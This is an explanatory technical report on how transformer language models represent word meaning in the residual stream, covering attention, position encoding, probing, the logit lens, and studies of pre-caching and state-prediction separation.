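# Can a word's meaning in context be read from a transformer's residual stream?

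## What does a transformer store at each word?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Almost all large ones today are transformers, a kind of neural network that turns each word into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and then alters that vector in a series of steps, called layers. By the last layer, a word's vector can contain a good deal of information about the surrounding text, so the vector for "bank" might show whether the word means the edge of a river or a place to keep money.

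Models that write text, such as the GPT series, also use the vector at "bank" to predict the next word. A researcher reading that vector therefore has to work out how much of it concerns "bank" and how much concerns what follows. Part of the answer can be deduced from the architecture, without an experiment.

### From text to vectors

A transformer works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens using a fixed vocabulary that the developers built beforehand from a large body of text. The usual method for building the vocabulary, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces. A common word like "bank" ends up as one token, while a rare word may take three or four. A word split into several tokens has a separate vector for each one, and in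 a model that generates text, only the last of these vectors can contain information from the whole word.

Every token has an index, which picks out one row of a table called the embedding matrix. That row is the token's static embedding. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), the tokenizer turns "thanks for all the" into four indices, and the model fetches the four matching rows. The lecture notes *Transformers* list 50,257 tokens for GPT-3 with 12,288 numbers each, about 618 million numbers in all. Training sets these numbers, and they don't change afterwards. The row for "bank" is the same in a mortgage contract as in a fishing guide, so it can hold at most some mixture of the word's senses.

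### What the layers add

A transformer keeps one vector at each token position, called the residual stream, which starts as the token's static embedding. Jurafsky and Martin take this description from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The vector's value after a given layer is called a hidden state.

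A layer has two parts. The first, attention, brings in information from other positions. The model multiplies each hidden state by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at i and at every earlier position, and divides each result by the square root of the number of entries in a key. It then applies a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. It multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results, and one more matrix maps the sum back to the size of the stream. Each layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The original transformer had eight heads per layer.

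The second part, the feed-forward network, processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to the result and multiplies by a second matrix. Most current models also have a normalisation step before each of the two parts, which rescales the entries of the vector to a standard range.

Write hᵢ(l) for the hidden state at position i after layer l. Then

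hᵢ(l) = hᵢ(l−1) + aᵢ(l) + fᵢ(l)

Here aᵢ(l) is the attention output, which depends on the previous layer's hidden states at positions 1 to i, and fᵢ(l) is the feed-forward output, which depends on hᵢ(l−1) + aᵢ(l). Applying the rule from the first layer to the last, layer L, gives

hᵢ(L) = hᵢ(0) + aᵢ(1) + fᵢ(1) + … + aᵢ(L) + fᵢ(L)

The starting vector is still a term in the sum after the last layer. No layer overwrites it, although a layer can cancel it by adding a vector that points the opposite way. Information moves from one position to another only through attention.

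Every term in the sum depends non-linearly on the terms before it, as the technical note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out. If a researcher adds a vector v to the stream at layer 5, the state at layer 20 does not simply change by v, because layers 6 to 20 now compute different outputs.

### From the last hidden state to the next token

After the last layer the model normalises the hidden state once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix U, which produces one score for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

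u = U · norm(hᵢ(L)),  P(next token = k) = exp(uₖ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, and after "the bank" the scores were 3 for "of", 2 for "to" and 0 for "piano". The probabilities would be about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. In many models, U is the transpose of the embedding matrix, so the model uses the same table to read tokens and to predict them. Lys, Gripon and colleagues note in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (2026) that this sharing is not common in models above 70 billion parameters.

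Training compares these probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the model's matrices to make that token more probable. It does this at all positions of a text in parallel, so the model's input includes the tokens it must predict. A causal mask prevents each position from using later ones by setting their attention scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero.

Lys and colleagues point out that the stream at position i starts from the embedding of token i, but its final value is trained to predict token i+1. In "the bank of the river", the stream at the second position starts as "bank" and has "of" as its target. Across the layers, the vector has to shift from representing "bank" to predicting "of", and the pressure to do so is strongest in the late layers.

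### Where position enters

Attention as described so far takes almost no account of word order. Shuffling the earlier tokens does not change the weighted sum at the first layer. Models therefore need a way to represent position, and the two common methods differ in how they affect the starting vector.

GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, has a second table with one trained vector for each position in the text. It adds the two vectors at the start:

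hᵢ(0) = e(tokenᵢ) + pᵢ

"Bank" as the second token of a text and "bank" as the ninth therefore start from different vectors. They differ by p₉ − p₂, which does not depend on the word's meaning.

*RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposed the alternative, rotary position encoding, which *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes as a core component of modern transformers. It leaves the embedding unchanged and instead rotates the queries and keys inside each attention layer. The model splits the query at position m into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates it by an angle mθ. It rotates the key at position n by nθ in the same way. Their dot product then depends on position only through the distance m − n. With θ = 0.1, a query at position 12 turns by 1.2 radians and a key at position 10 by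 1.0, a gap of 0.2. At positions 112 and 110, the angles are 11.2 and 11.0, and the gap is the same. Each pair has its own θ, from 1 down to roughly one ten-thousandth, so some pairs respond to small distances and others only to large ones. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that some models rotate only part of each query and key and leave the rest to match on content regardless of distance.

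The equations in *Translution* (2025) show that the values are not rotated. Position therefore affects how much the model takes from each earlier token, but does not directly change the value it takes. In a model with rotary encoding and no added position vector, hᵢ(0) for "bank" is the same vector wherever the word appears, and it represents only the token.

Later hidden states can still carry traces of position, since they depend on attention weights that depended on distance. Even without positional encoding, the causal mask would provide some information about position, because the first token can attend only to itself, the second to two tokens, and each later token to one more. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) mentions this implicit dependence as the only exception to attention's insensitivity to token order.

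### Four things in one vector

A contextual representation is a vector for one occurrence of a word that depends on the surrounding text and reflects what the word means there. A hidden state easily meets the first condition, since from the first layer on it can vary with the text before it. But it can vary for many reasons, most of which need not involve the word's sense, so we need evidence that it also reflects the word's meaning.

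In the sentence "On the old piano the keys near the window are yellow", the hidden state at "keys" may carry four kinds of information. It may carry the identity of the token just read, "keys" as opposed to "notes" or "pedals". It may carry the word's meaning here, the levers of a piano as opposed to things that open locks. It may also carry information for use later in the sentence. Three words later, at "window", the model has to predict "are" and not "is", which depends on the subject being plural, and attention can fetch this from the stream at "keys". The state may also carry a prediction of the next token, "near" or some likelier candidate.

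All of this is stored in the same few thousand numbers. Jurafsky and Martin write that the stream at each position uses different subspaces, or sets of directions, to hold information about the current token and about its neighbours. Finding one kind of information therefore does not rule out the others.

They also overlap. Being plural is part of what "keys" means in the sentence and is also needed at "window", and knowing that the keys belong to a piano changes which words are likely to come next. But each calls for different evidence. To test for the token's identity, a researcher can compare the hidden state with the static embedding. To test for the forecast, the natural tool is the model's own unembedding. To test for information needed at later positions, a researcher can alter the state and observe the later outputs. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language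 Models* explains that a small change at one position can shift the final hidden states there and at every later position. It can never shift those at earlier positions. To test for meaning, a researcher has to compare different senses of the same token, such as "bank".

The loss at each position measures how well the model predicts the next token, and the losses at later positions encourage it to store information here that improves those later predictions. No term in the loss measures how well the model represents the current word's meaning, so a decoder represents that meaning only to the extent that doing so improves a prediction at this position or a later one. That extent may well be large, since it is hard to continue a text about a river bank without some information about which kind of bank it is.

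### Two banks with the same vector

Decoder models are transformers with a causal mask, trained to predict the next token. We can compare such a model's hidden states at "bank" in the phrases "the bank of the river" and "the bank to save money".

Both texts read "the bank" up to that point, so the static embeddings and positions are the same. In the first layer, attention at "bank" can draw only on "the" and "bank", whose vectors are the same in both texts, so it returns the same output, and so does the feed-forward network that follows. The second layer therefore starts from identical states, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer. Apart from rounding error in the hardware, the two occurrences of "bank" have identical hidden states at every layer, and the model assigns the same next-word probabilities in both texts, even though one continues with "of" and the other with "to".

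No method of reading the vector can tell these two occurrences apart, and a larger or better model would not help, because the information that distinguishes them comes later in the text. At "river", attention can combine that word with information from "bank", but the result goes into the stream at "river", and the states at "bank" do not change. A test of word meaning that includes many such phrases will therefore make a decoder look poor at telling senses apart, regardless of how it represents them.

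Human readers have the same difficulty. Jurafsky and Martin use the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", which could continue "was too tired" or "was too wide". A reader who has reached "it" cannot yet know whether it refers to the chicken or the road, and a good representation at that point might have aspects of both. A person can revise the interpretation three words later, at "tired" or "wide", but a decoder can make an equivalent revision only in the vectors of the later words.

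When the clue comes before the word, as in "the river bank" and "the savings bank" (with one token per word), the starting vector at "bank" is still the same in both phrases, even in GPT-2, because "bank" is third each time. The two streams can first differ at the attention output of the first layer, which draws on "river" in one phrase and "savings" in the other. This information is fairly crude, because each earlier word is still represented by its static embedding. From the second layer on, attention at "bank" can also draw on context that the earlier positions have gathered.

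A word's vectors can differ between contexts even when its sense is the same. The vectors for "bank" in "the north bank" and "the south bank" can diverge at the same point, though the word may mean the same thing in both. If meaning can be read from the vectors, occurrences with the same sense should lie closer together than occurrences with different senses, and how well they do so has to be measured.

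### Encoders, where the target is the word itself

Encoder models such as BERT have nearly the same architecture as decoders. In a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe the change to attention as the removal of one step, the mask, which lets every position draw on the whole text. In "the bank of the river", the stream at "bank" can then take in "river" as early as the first layer, so the two phrases that a decoder cannot separate at "bank" become separable there.

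Without the causal mask, predicting the next token would be trivial, so encoders need a different training task. BERT's training procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random. It replaces 80% of these with a special mask token and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The model then has to predict the original token at each chosen position. Since an unmasked word might also be one of the chosen tokens, and might be wrong, the model has reason to work out which word belongs at every position.

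In an encoder, the column at "bank" is used to predict the token at that same position from the text on both sides, so it doesn't have to shift from representing one token to predicting the next. The drawbacks are that the model is of little use for writing text and that only the chosen 15% of tokens contribute to the loss.

An encoder can draw on more text at each word than a decoder can, and it is also trained on a different target. If an encoder's vectors separate the senses of "bank" better than a decoder's, either difference could be the reason, and finding out which takes a further experiment.

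### Three ways to read a hidden state

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a label, such as a word's sense, from a weighted sum of a hidden state's entries. The researcher freezes the model and trains only the probe. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a standard way to evaluate representations and distinguishes eight places within a layer where a probe can be attached. In this report, a hidden state is the last of these, the output of the whole layer.

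Cosine similarity needs no training. It is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the hidden state of an earlier layer, then lists the tokens with the highest scores. These steps give the model's actual prediction at the last layer, but using them at an earlier layer assumes that directions in the residual stream already have the same meaning there as at the last layer. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that the stream's additive form does not guarantee this.

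## Why do the later layers serve prediction?

Information in a hidden state is useful only if some later part of the model can read it. Since attention in each layer takes the previous layer's hidden states as input, later positions can read hᵢ(l) only in the L − l layers from l + 1 to L. Only the unembedding reads the last layer's hidden state, hᵢ(L).

Suppose a model has 12 layers and "bank" is the third token in a text of 20. The 17 later positions can each read the state at "bank" after layer 4 in the eight remaining layers, which gives 136 opportunities to read it. After layer 11, only layer 12 remains, so there are 17 opportunities, and after layer 12 there are none.

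Layer 12, the last layer, computes the keys and values for "bank" from the state after layer 11. Later positions can use those keys and values, but whatever the layer's attention and feed-forward network then add to the stream at "bank" can affect only the prediction of the next token.

The meaning of "bank" matters in the last hidden state only if it changes the next token's scores. Suppose the best probabilities for the next token were the same after "she walked to the river bank" and "she walked to the savings bank". The model could then end with the same vector at "bank" in both sentences and predict the next token equally well, even though the word has different senses.

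### Leftovers in the last hidden state

Information stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it, even if it is no longer useful. Training encourages layers to cancel leftover information only if it makes the prediction worse, and some of it hardly affects the prediction. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so if leftover information adds 1 to all three scores in the earlier example (3, 2 and 0), the probabilities are still 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Leftover information that changes only the scores of very improbable tokens also does little harm.

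The last hidden state also provably keeps more than the prediction needs. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different texts give different final hidden states at their last token, with probability one over the random initial weights. They then compared about 5 billion pairs of texts and found no pair with the same last-token state at any layer of the models they tested.

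They also wrote an algorithm that recovers a text from its hidden states at one layer. It works from left to right, trying candidates for each token until one produces the observed state. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test texts, each 20 tokens long, without an error.

So the last hidden state at "bank" in "the river bank" is almost certainly different from the one in "the savings bank", but the difference may be very small, since the theorem sets no minimum. The proof doesn't cover "the bank of the river" and "the bank to save money", because the two texts are the same up to "bank". The algorithm also needs the states at every position, and it runs the model to check each guess. Its success does not mean that a linear probe could find the sense of "bank" in the last state, or that the model uses it there.

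### How much later positions use late states

The number of remaining layers limits how often later positions can read a state, but it doesn't show how much they depend on it. To measure that dependence, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) changed the hidden states of all earlier tokens at a chosen layer k and left the current token alone (*Attend First, Consolidate Later*). In one version, they froze the earlier tokens, so the current token kept reading their layer-k states in every layer above k. In another, they replaced those states with random vectors of the same length.

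In one experiment, three 32-layer models were asked for the capitals of 194 countries. Freezing the earlier tokens' states in the top half of the layers made almost no difference to the answers, and neither did replacing them with random vectors in the top 30%. Between the middle of the model and roughly layer 22, random vectors did hurt the answers, so the current token evidently still depended on the earlier states there. Further processing of those states was unnecessary.

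They also replaced the state at "Italy" in the question "What is the capital of Italy?" with the state at "France" from a second prompt. The models answered "Paris" when the swap was below the top third of the layers, but still answered "Rome" when it was in the top third, so by then the later positions had already received the information they used from "Italy".

Other tasks depended more on late states. On SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, one of the three models, Mistral-7B, matched its normal accuracy only when the change came after layer 30. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz tested a fourth model on one-digit sums and found that random vectors were harmless only in the top 10% of the layers. When they skipped attention in the upper layers, accuracy on the sums fell to chance.

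Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found a similar pattern in the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time, only for the tokens up to a chosen point, and measured how much the computation changed at later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half had hardly any effect on later tokens, yet those layers mattered for the prediction at the current position. Some layers at the very top did affect later tokens, which was unexpected because few layers remained above them to use their output. The experiment used ten maths problems, so the pattern may differ on ordinary prose.

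An interpretability team at Google DeepMind compared the hidden states of a token in its full context with those of the same token when the model saw only the five most recent tokens. The similarity fell over roughly the first ten layers, levelled off, then rose in the final layer. The team guessed that the model clears out long-range information at the end, when all that remains is to predict the next token, which often requires only nearby words. They had expected the rise to begin several layers earlier.

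### The training gradient at one position

Training changes the weights according to the gradient of the loss, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise or fall with each weight. A text of n tokens has n − 1 losses, one for each position whose next token is known. Write Jₖ for the loss at position k, and J for their average:

J = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ₋₁) / (n − 1)

The model applies the same weights at every position. To see what each position contributes, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, treat them as separate copies, θ₁ at position 1, θ₂ at position 2 and so on. By the chain rule, the gradient for the shared weights is the sum of the gradients for the copies. The causal mask prevents the copy at position i from affecting any earlier loss, so only Jᵢ and the losses after it remain. Position i therefore contributes

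1/(n − 1) · [ ∇ᵢJᵢ + (∇ᵢJᵢ₊₁ + … + ∇ᵢJₙ₋₁) ]

where ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to θᵢ. The term ∇ᵢJᵢ improves the prediction of the next token. The terms in round brackets improve later predictions, and they reach position i only through attention, because later positions read its keys and values. Monea and colleagues call these two parts "prediction" and "state".

The four-token text "The river bank flooded" has three prediction losses, one each for "river", "bank" and "flooded". The table lists which of these losses depend on the hidden states at each position.

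| Position | Token | Losses that depend on its states before the last layer | Losses that depend on its last hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | J₁, J₂, J₃ | J₁ |
| 2 | river | J₂, J₃ | J₂ |
| 3 | bank | J₃ | J₃ |

The states at "The" contribute to three predictions, and those at "bank" to only one. Training on this text therefore doesn't encourage the model to store information at "bank" for later predictions. Training on a longer text would, and since the weights are shared, what the model learns from long texts also applies to short ones. But the last hidden state at each position gets a gradient from only one loss, however long the text is.

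With four tokens, the formula has three prediction terms and three state terms. With 4,096 tokens, the length that Monea and colleagues used, it has 4,095 prediction terms and about 8.4 million state terms. Many of the state terms are probably close to zero, because a single word seldom matters thousands of tokens later, so we can't determine from the counts alone which part influences training more.

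### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Later positions use information from earlier ones. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) proposed two explanations for why that information is there. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position because it will help at later ones, even if it doesn't help predict the next token. With breadcrumbs, the model computes what it needs to predict the next token, and the same information happens to be useful later.

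In "The river bank flooded and the water reached the houses", the sense of "bank" helps to predict "flooded", so computing it is useful even if no more words follow. If the same information is then used at the position before "water", it is a breadcrumb.

Clear cases of pre-caching are hard to find by inspecting ordinary text. In "the keys near the window are yellow", the plural already helps to predict the next word at "keys", because "are" is a likely candidate there. The plural may look like pre-caching because the actual next word, "near", fits one key as well as several, but the model has no access to that word at "keys".

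Wu and colleagues therefore removed the training signal that produces it. In their "myopic training", the model still reads earlier hidden states through attention, but the loss at one position no longer changes how the model computes the states at earlier positions. In the formula above, this keeps ∇ᵢJᵢ and drops the terms in round brackets. The key and value matrices can still learn to make better use of what earlier states happen to contain. The myopia gap is the difference in loss between the best myopic model and the best ordinary one. If breadcrumbs are enough, the gap should be small.

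### A task that requires pre-caching

They first tried this on an artificial task in which planning ahead is almost unavoidable. At each step n, a two-layer transformer receives a random number xₙ and the result of a biased coin toss. On tails it has to output xₙ. On heads, which come up with probability p, it has to output

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

Computing ten sines at once is hard for a single layer. A model can more easily compute one sine at each position in the first layer, then use attention in the second layer to add up the last ten. But the sine of the current number doesn't help with the current output, so only the losses at later positions can train the model to compute it. The table shows the resulting losses, divided by p. A model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.26.

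| Training | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

Models trained myopically did little better than always answering zero, and at p = 1 they did no better. In the ordinary models, a linear probe could read the sine of the current number from the state after the first layer, even at p = 0.01, where a given sine has a 90% chance of never being used.

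The same models left unneeded information in their last hidden state. After the second layer, Wu and colleagues still found the sine of the current number and many of the earlier inputs there, in directions separate from the one that held the sum. Only the output matrix removed them, which is easy in this task because the output is a single number and the matrix reads one direction out of 128. A language model's unembedding scores tens of thousands of tokens and reads many more directions, so fewer directions can hold unneeded information without affecting the output.

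### The same training on ordinary text

On natural language, the myopia gap was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens. They measured the loss in nats, as the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The loss was 3.28 nats with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, a gap of 0.12. A model that could not read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. Reading the context lowered the loss by 2.05 nats with ordinary training and 1.93 with myopic training, so breadcrumbs alone provided about 94% of the benefit.

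They also measured how much worse the ordinary model predicts at the current position because it stores information for later ones. They froze that model and trained a second one to predict only the next token, using the frozen model's states for all earlier tokens. The second model's loss was 3.26 nats, 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. In a model of this size, storing information for later seems to worsen the current prediction very little.

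Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the gap grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards. This is weaker evidence than the GPT-2 result, because they started from weights that ordinary training had already produced. Myopic training may have damaged more pre-caching in the larger models because they had more of it to begin with. Even the largest of these models is small compared with current ones, and sequences of 64 tokens leave little room for planning to help later predictions.

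Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on simple children's stories. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. Their myopic training is stricter because it also stops later losses from updating the key and value matrices, which may partly explain the larger gap.

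Linear probes read a word's part of speech and grammatical role about equally well from both sets of models, even though one set had a higher loss. Predicting the immediate next token is apparently enough for a model to learn simple syntax. Rofin and colleagues did not test word senses, but the same could well be true of a sense that affects the next token.

They also describe a third way information can end up where it isn't needed, which they call circuit sharing. The model runs the same weights at every position, so a computation it learns because it is useful at some positions will also run at others where it isn't. For example, a model might work out the sense of "bank" in a sentence where the sense makes no difference, because doing so is useful in other sentences.

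They found signs of this in a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes could read the whole board from its hidden states, including squares that had no influence on which moves were legal next. The training signal for those squares came from later losses and shared weights, with no measurable contribution from the next-move loss. The probes were less accurate on these squares than on the ones that mattered for the next move, and the gap grew in the deeper layers.

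For a larger language model, Gemma 2, they used an auxiliary network to split the hidden states into separate features. They removed the features one at a time and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. They also trained a linear map to guess tokens up to five places beyond the next one. The map relied less on features that mattered mostly for later predictions than on features that mattered for the next token. So when a hidden state carries information about later words, it is probably mainly through breadcrumbs, features that also serve the next prediction. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise found that models trained on next-token prediction carry information about distant tokens when the task requires it, but mostly about the next few tokens on other tasks.

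### Do the two jobs compete?

If one vector has to both predict the next token and store information for later, the two jobs may interfere with each other. Monea and colleagues tested this with the State-Prediction Separation Transformer (SPS), which gives each job its own vector. They inserted the same extra token, called the predict token, after every token of the text. The model makes its predictions at the predict tokens, and the training loss applies only there, so the vector at "bank" no longer has to predict anything.

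Later positions can read the keys and values at "bank" for the rest of the text, but they can read those at a predict token only for the next 64 tokens. Both kinds of token use the same weights. A predict token has the same position number as the word before it, so adding predict tokens doesn't change the distances between words.

Monea and colleagues trained SPS and a standard transformer at five sizes, from 53 million to 1.678 billion parameters, on 20 billion tokens of educational web text. SPS had the lower validation loss at every size, by 0.042 nats for the smallest model and 0.068 for the largest. At the largest size, SPS therefore gave the correct token a probability about 7% higher, on geometric average, than the standard transformer did.

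Adding a token after every word also nearly doubles the computation, which could improve the predictions by itself. Two controls account for this. 2x Memory keeps the keys and values of both the words and the predict tokens for the rest of the text. This gives later positions twice as much to read, but the predict tokens are again used for both prediction and storage. Delayed State keeps the keys and values of the predict tokens and drops those of the words after 64 tokens. It matches SPS in computation and long-term storage, but uses a single vector to both predict and store. The table gives the validation losses in nats.

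| Parameters | Standard | 2x Memory | Delayed State | SPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 3.107 | 3.073 | 3.086 | 3.065 |
| 131 million | 2.858 | 2.829 | 2.829 | 2.810 |
| 379 million | 2.648 | 2.610 | 2.611 | 2.591 |
| 831 million | 2.537 | 2.495 | 2.491 | 2.470 |
| 1.678 billion | 2.458 | 2.411 | 2.410 | 2.390 |

SPS beats both controls at every size, so more computation and more storage don't explain the whole gain, though they do explain much of it. Delayed State achieves half of the improvement in the smallest model (0.021 of 0.042 nats) and about 70% in the largest (0.048 of 0.068). SPS's advantage over Delayed State stays between 0.019 and 0.021 nats at all sizes. Delayed State's growing gain therefore accounts for almost all of the widening with size that Monea and colleagues stress in the gap between SPS and the standard model.

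A better estimate of separation's contribution is therefore about 0.02 nats, which is small but probably not noise. Most of the results come from a single training run, but when Monea and colleagues repeated the 131-million-parameter comparison with three random seeds and half the data, SPS still beat Delayed State by 0.015 nats (p < 0.005).

The two designs differ in where the stored vector starts as well as in whether they combine the jobs, and even this estimate doesn't account for that. In SPS the vector starts as the word's embedding, whereas in Delayed State it starts as the predict token, which is always the same, so information about the word has to arrive through attention. Results for another variant, Reverse SPS, suggest that this could matter. Reverse SPS also keeps the jobs apart, but it stores information at the predict tokens and makes its predictions at the words, and it did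 worse than SPS for every tested length of the 64-token window.

The gradients fit the idea of competition better. Monea and colleagues measured how strongly the loss k tokens ahead acts on the weights at a position, relative to the loss at that position. This ratio was higher for the word vectors in SPS than in a standard model at every distance they tested, up to 512 tokens, and lower for the predict tokens. The word vectors also became more important to later predictions. Limiting long-term storage to the last 64 tokens raised the loss 1.4 to 2.2 times as much in SPS as in Delayed State.

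The word vectors in SPS also don't go through an unembedding, so nothing uses them after the last layer. Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, removed what the top layer adds to them, and the loss did not change.

Whether separation is worth the extra computation is less clear. For the same amount of training computation, the standard transformer is better at small budgets, and SPS overtakes it only at about 2 × 10²⁰ operations. In *Almost Free State Prediction Separation*, a follow-up that shares several authors with the original paper, Langford, Godey and colleagues (2026) went further and stopped other positions from reading the prediction vectors. With one billion parameters, their model's loss was 0.028 nats lower than a standard model's after training on the same number of tokens. For the same number of operations, it was 0.006 nats higher, unless they added the second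 stream only late in training, in which case it was 0.005 to 0.009 nats lower than the standard model's. *Decode-Branch Transformers* (2026) proposes a similar design, in which the main stream never reads the added one.

Kim compared a 12-layer transformer with a model that has six layers for storing and six for predicting, each with its own weights. The two models used the same number of operations and had the same number of parameters outside the embedding tables, and the separated model's loss was 0.027 nats lower. This is better evidence for competition because the separated model uses no extra computation, although it does have an additional embedding table.

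None of these experiments tested word senses. Monea and colleagues use "state" for anything that helps with later predictions, and much of it may have little to do with the current word's meaning. For example, Kim's probes could read the previous token from the storing vectors up to their top layer, while the predicting vectors gradually lost it. A word's sense can also help with both the next prediction and later ones. The river sense of "bank" helps to predict "flooded" immediately and "water" a few words later, so we can't tell from a lower loss which of the two vectors contains it.

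## At what depth does the vector turn from the current word to the next?

Since at least 2019, researchers have looked for the depth at which the vector turns from representing the current word to predicting the next one. Their answers range from the first layer to the last two, and much of the disagreement arises because they measured different things.

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained six-layer transformers on the same text, from the same starting weights, but for different tasks. One model predicted the next token, and another restored masked tokens, as BERT does. They sorted the hidden states of the 1,000 most frequent tokens into 10,000 clusters of similar vectors, then calculated how much knowing a state's cluster reduces uncertainty about the token at that position. A cluster containing only states of "is"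 leaves no uncertainty, while one with equal numbers of "is", "are", "was" and "were" leaves two bits.

In the next-token model, the clusters contained less information about the current token and more about the next token at each higher layer. In the masked model, information about the current token also fell at first, but it rose again in the top two layers, where the model has to predict the token at that position.

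Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different texts almost certainly end in different hidden states, so the fall can't mean that the model destroyed the information. Instead, states of the same word lay further apart in the higher layers and mixed with those of other words. The more recent studies also measure how easily a particular tool can read the word, and they use different tools.

### One sentence, layer by layer

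Lys and colleagues applied the logit lens to Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer Google model that uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. One of their texts was a Wikipedia article on the Fourier transform, which includes the phrase "musical chord into the intensities of its". The table shows the top-scoring tokens at four positions in this phrase. Where layers in a group differ, the cell lists several tokens.

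| Layers | At "musical" | At "chord" | At "the" | At "intensities" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | musical | chord | the | intensities, myself |
| 7–9 | musical | chord | the | itself |
| 10 | musical | chords | the | itself |
| 11–13 | musical | itself | various, WithMany, transfieras | itself |
| 14–17 | musical | itself | SequentialGroup, various, individual | itself |
| 18–20 | musical | into | individual | itself, of |
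| 21–26 | instrument | into | various, frequency, frequencies | of |
| Next word in the text | chord | into | intensities | of |

At "chord", the lens gives the current word up to layer 9 and the next word from layer 18. In between, it mostly gives "itself", which is neither. At "the", some middle-layer tokens look like names from computer code. At "musical", the current word remains the top token until layer 20, and then "instrument" replaces it. That is a sensible prediction, although the text continues with "chord".

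To find a typical depth, Lys and colleagues decoded 1,000 sequences from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. At each layer, they counted how often the current token and the next token were among the five highest-scoring tokens. The next token began to appear more often than the current one near layer 17, about two-thirds of the way through the model. This is an average over tokens that turn at different depths, as "chord" and "musical" do. The measure also depends on the token that actually came next, so a position where the model settles early on a wrong prediction may never count as having turned.

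They also used a continuous measure, which places the hidden state h on the line between the embeddings of the two tokens:

s = (h − e_current) · (e_next − e_current) / ‖e_next − e_current‖²

The score s is the vector's position along the line from the current token's embedding, where s = 0, to the next token's, where s = 1. It rose with depth in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, at somewhat different layers in each. But s measures only the balance between these two tokens, so anything the vector contains at right angles to the line has no effect on it. For example, if e_current = (1, 0) and e_next = (0, 1), the states (0.5, 0.5) and (5, 5) both give s = 0.5.

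Lys and colleagues suspected that information left over from the current token interferes with the prediction, so they trained 12-layer models in which one layer receives a weakened copy of the stream. Weakening it helped most at the first layer and second most at the last. When they learned the choice of layer during training, the result was the last layer, and scores on four test sets rose by 0.3 to 0.8 points. Neither layer is near the crossing at two-thirds of the depth, so the crossing doesn't seem to mark a layer where the model particularly benefits from dropping the current word.

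### The effect of a shared embedding table

The early rows of the table are less informative than they look. At layer 0, the hidden state at "chord" is the embedding of "chord". Gemma also rescales it, which does not change its direction. The logit lens takes the dot product of that vector with every row of the unembedding matrix. If the model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, one of those rows is the embedding of "chord". That row usually gets the highest score, so the lens gives the current word before any layer has computed anything.

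In a model with separate embedding and unembedding tables, training adjusts the unembedding row for "chord" to match the final hidden states at positions just before "chord", such as the one at "musical". Training does not specifically push that row to match the embedding of "chord".

Suppose the embedding of "chord" is (1, 0) and that of "into" is (0, 1). With a shared table, the lens at layer 0 gives "chord" a score of 1 and "into" a score of 0. If the unembedding is separate, with (0, 1) for "chord" and (1, 0) for "into", the same hidden state produces the reverse scores, and the lens outputs "into".

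Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Reference Frames*, applied the logit lens to the embeddings of two models. In SmolLM3-3B, which uses the same table for input and output, the lens gave the input token at most positions. In OLMo3-7B, which has separate tables, it almost never did, even though the vector at that point contains only the token's identity. So when the lens fails to find the current word, that is no evidence that the word is missing. The lens's success in the early layers of Gemma may also be due in large part to the shared table.

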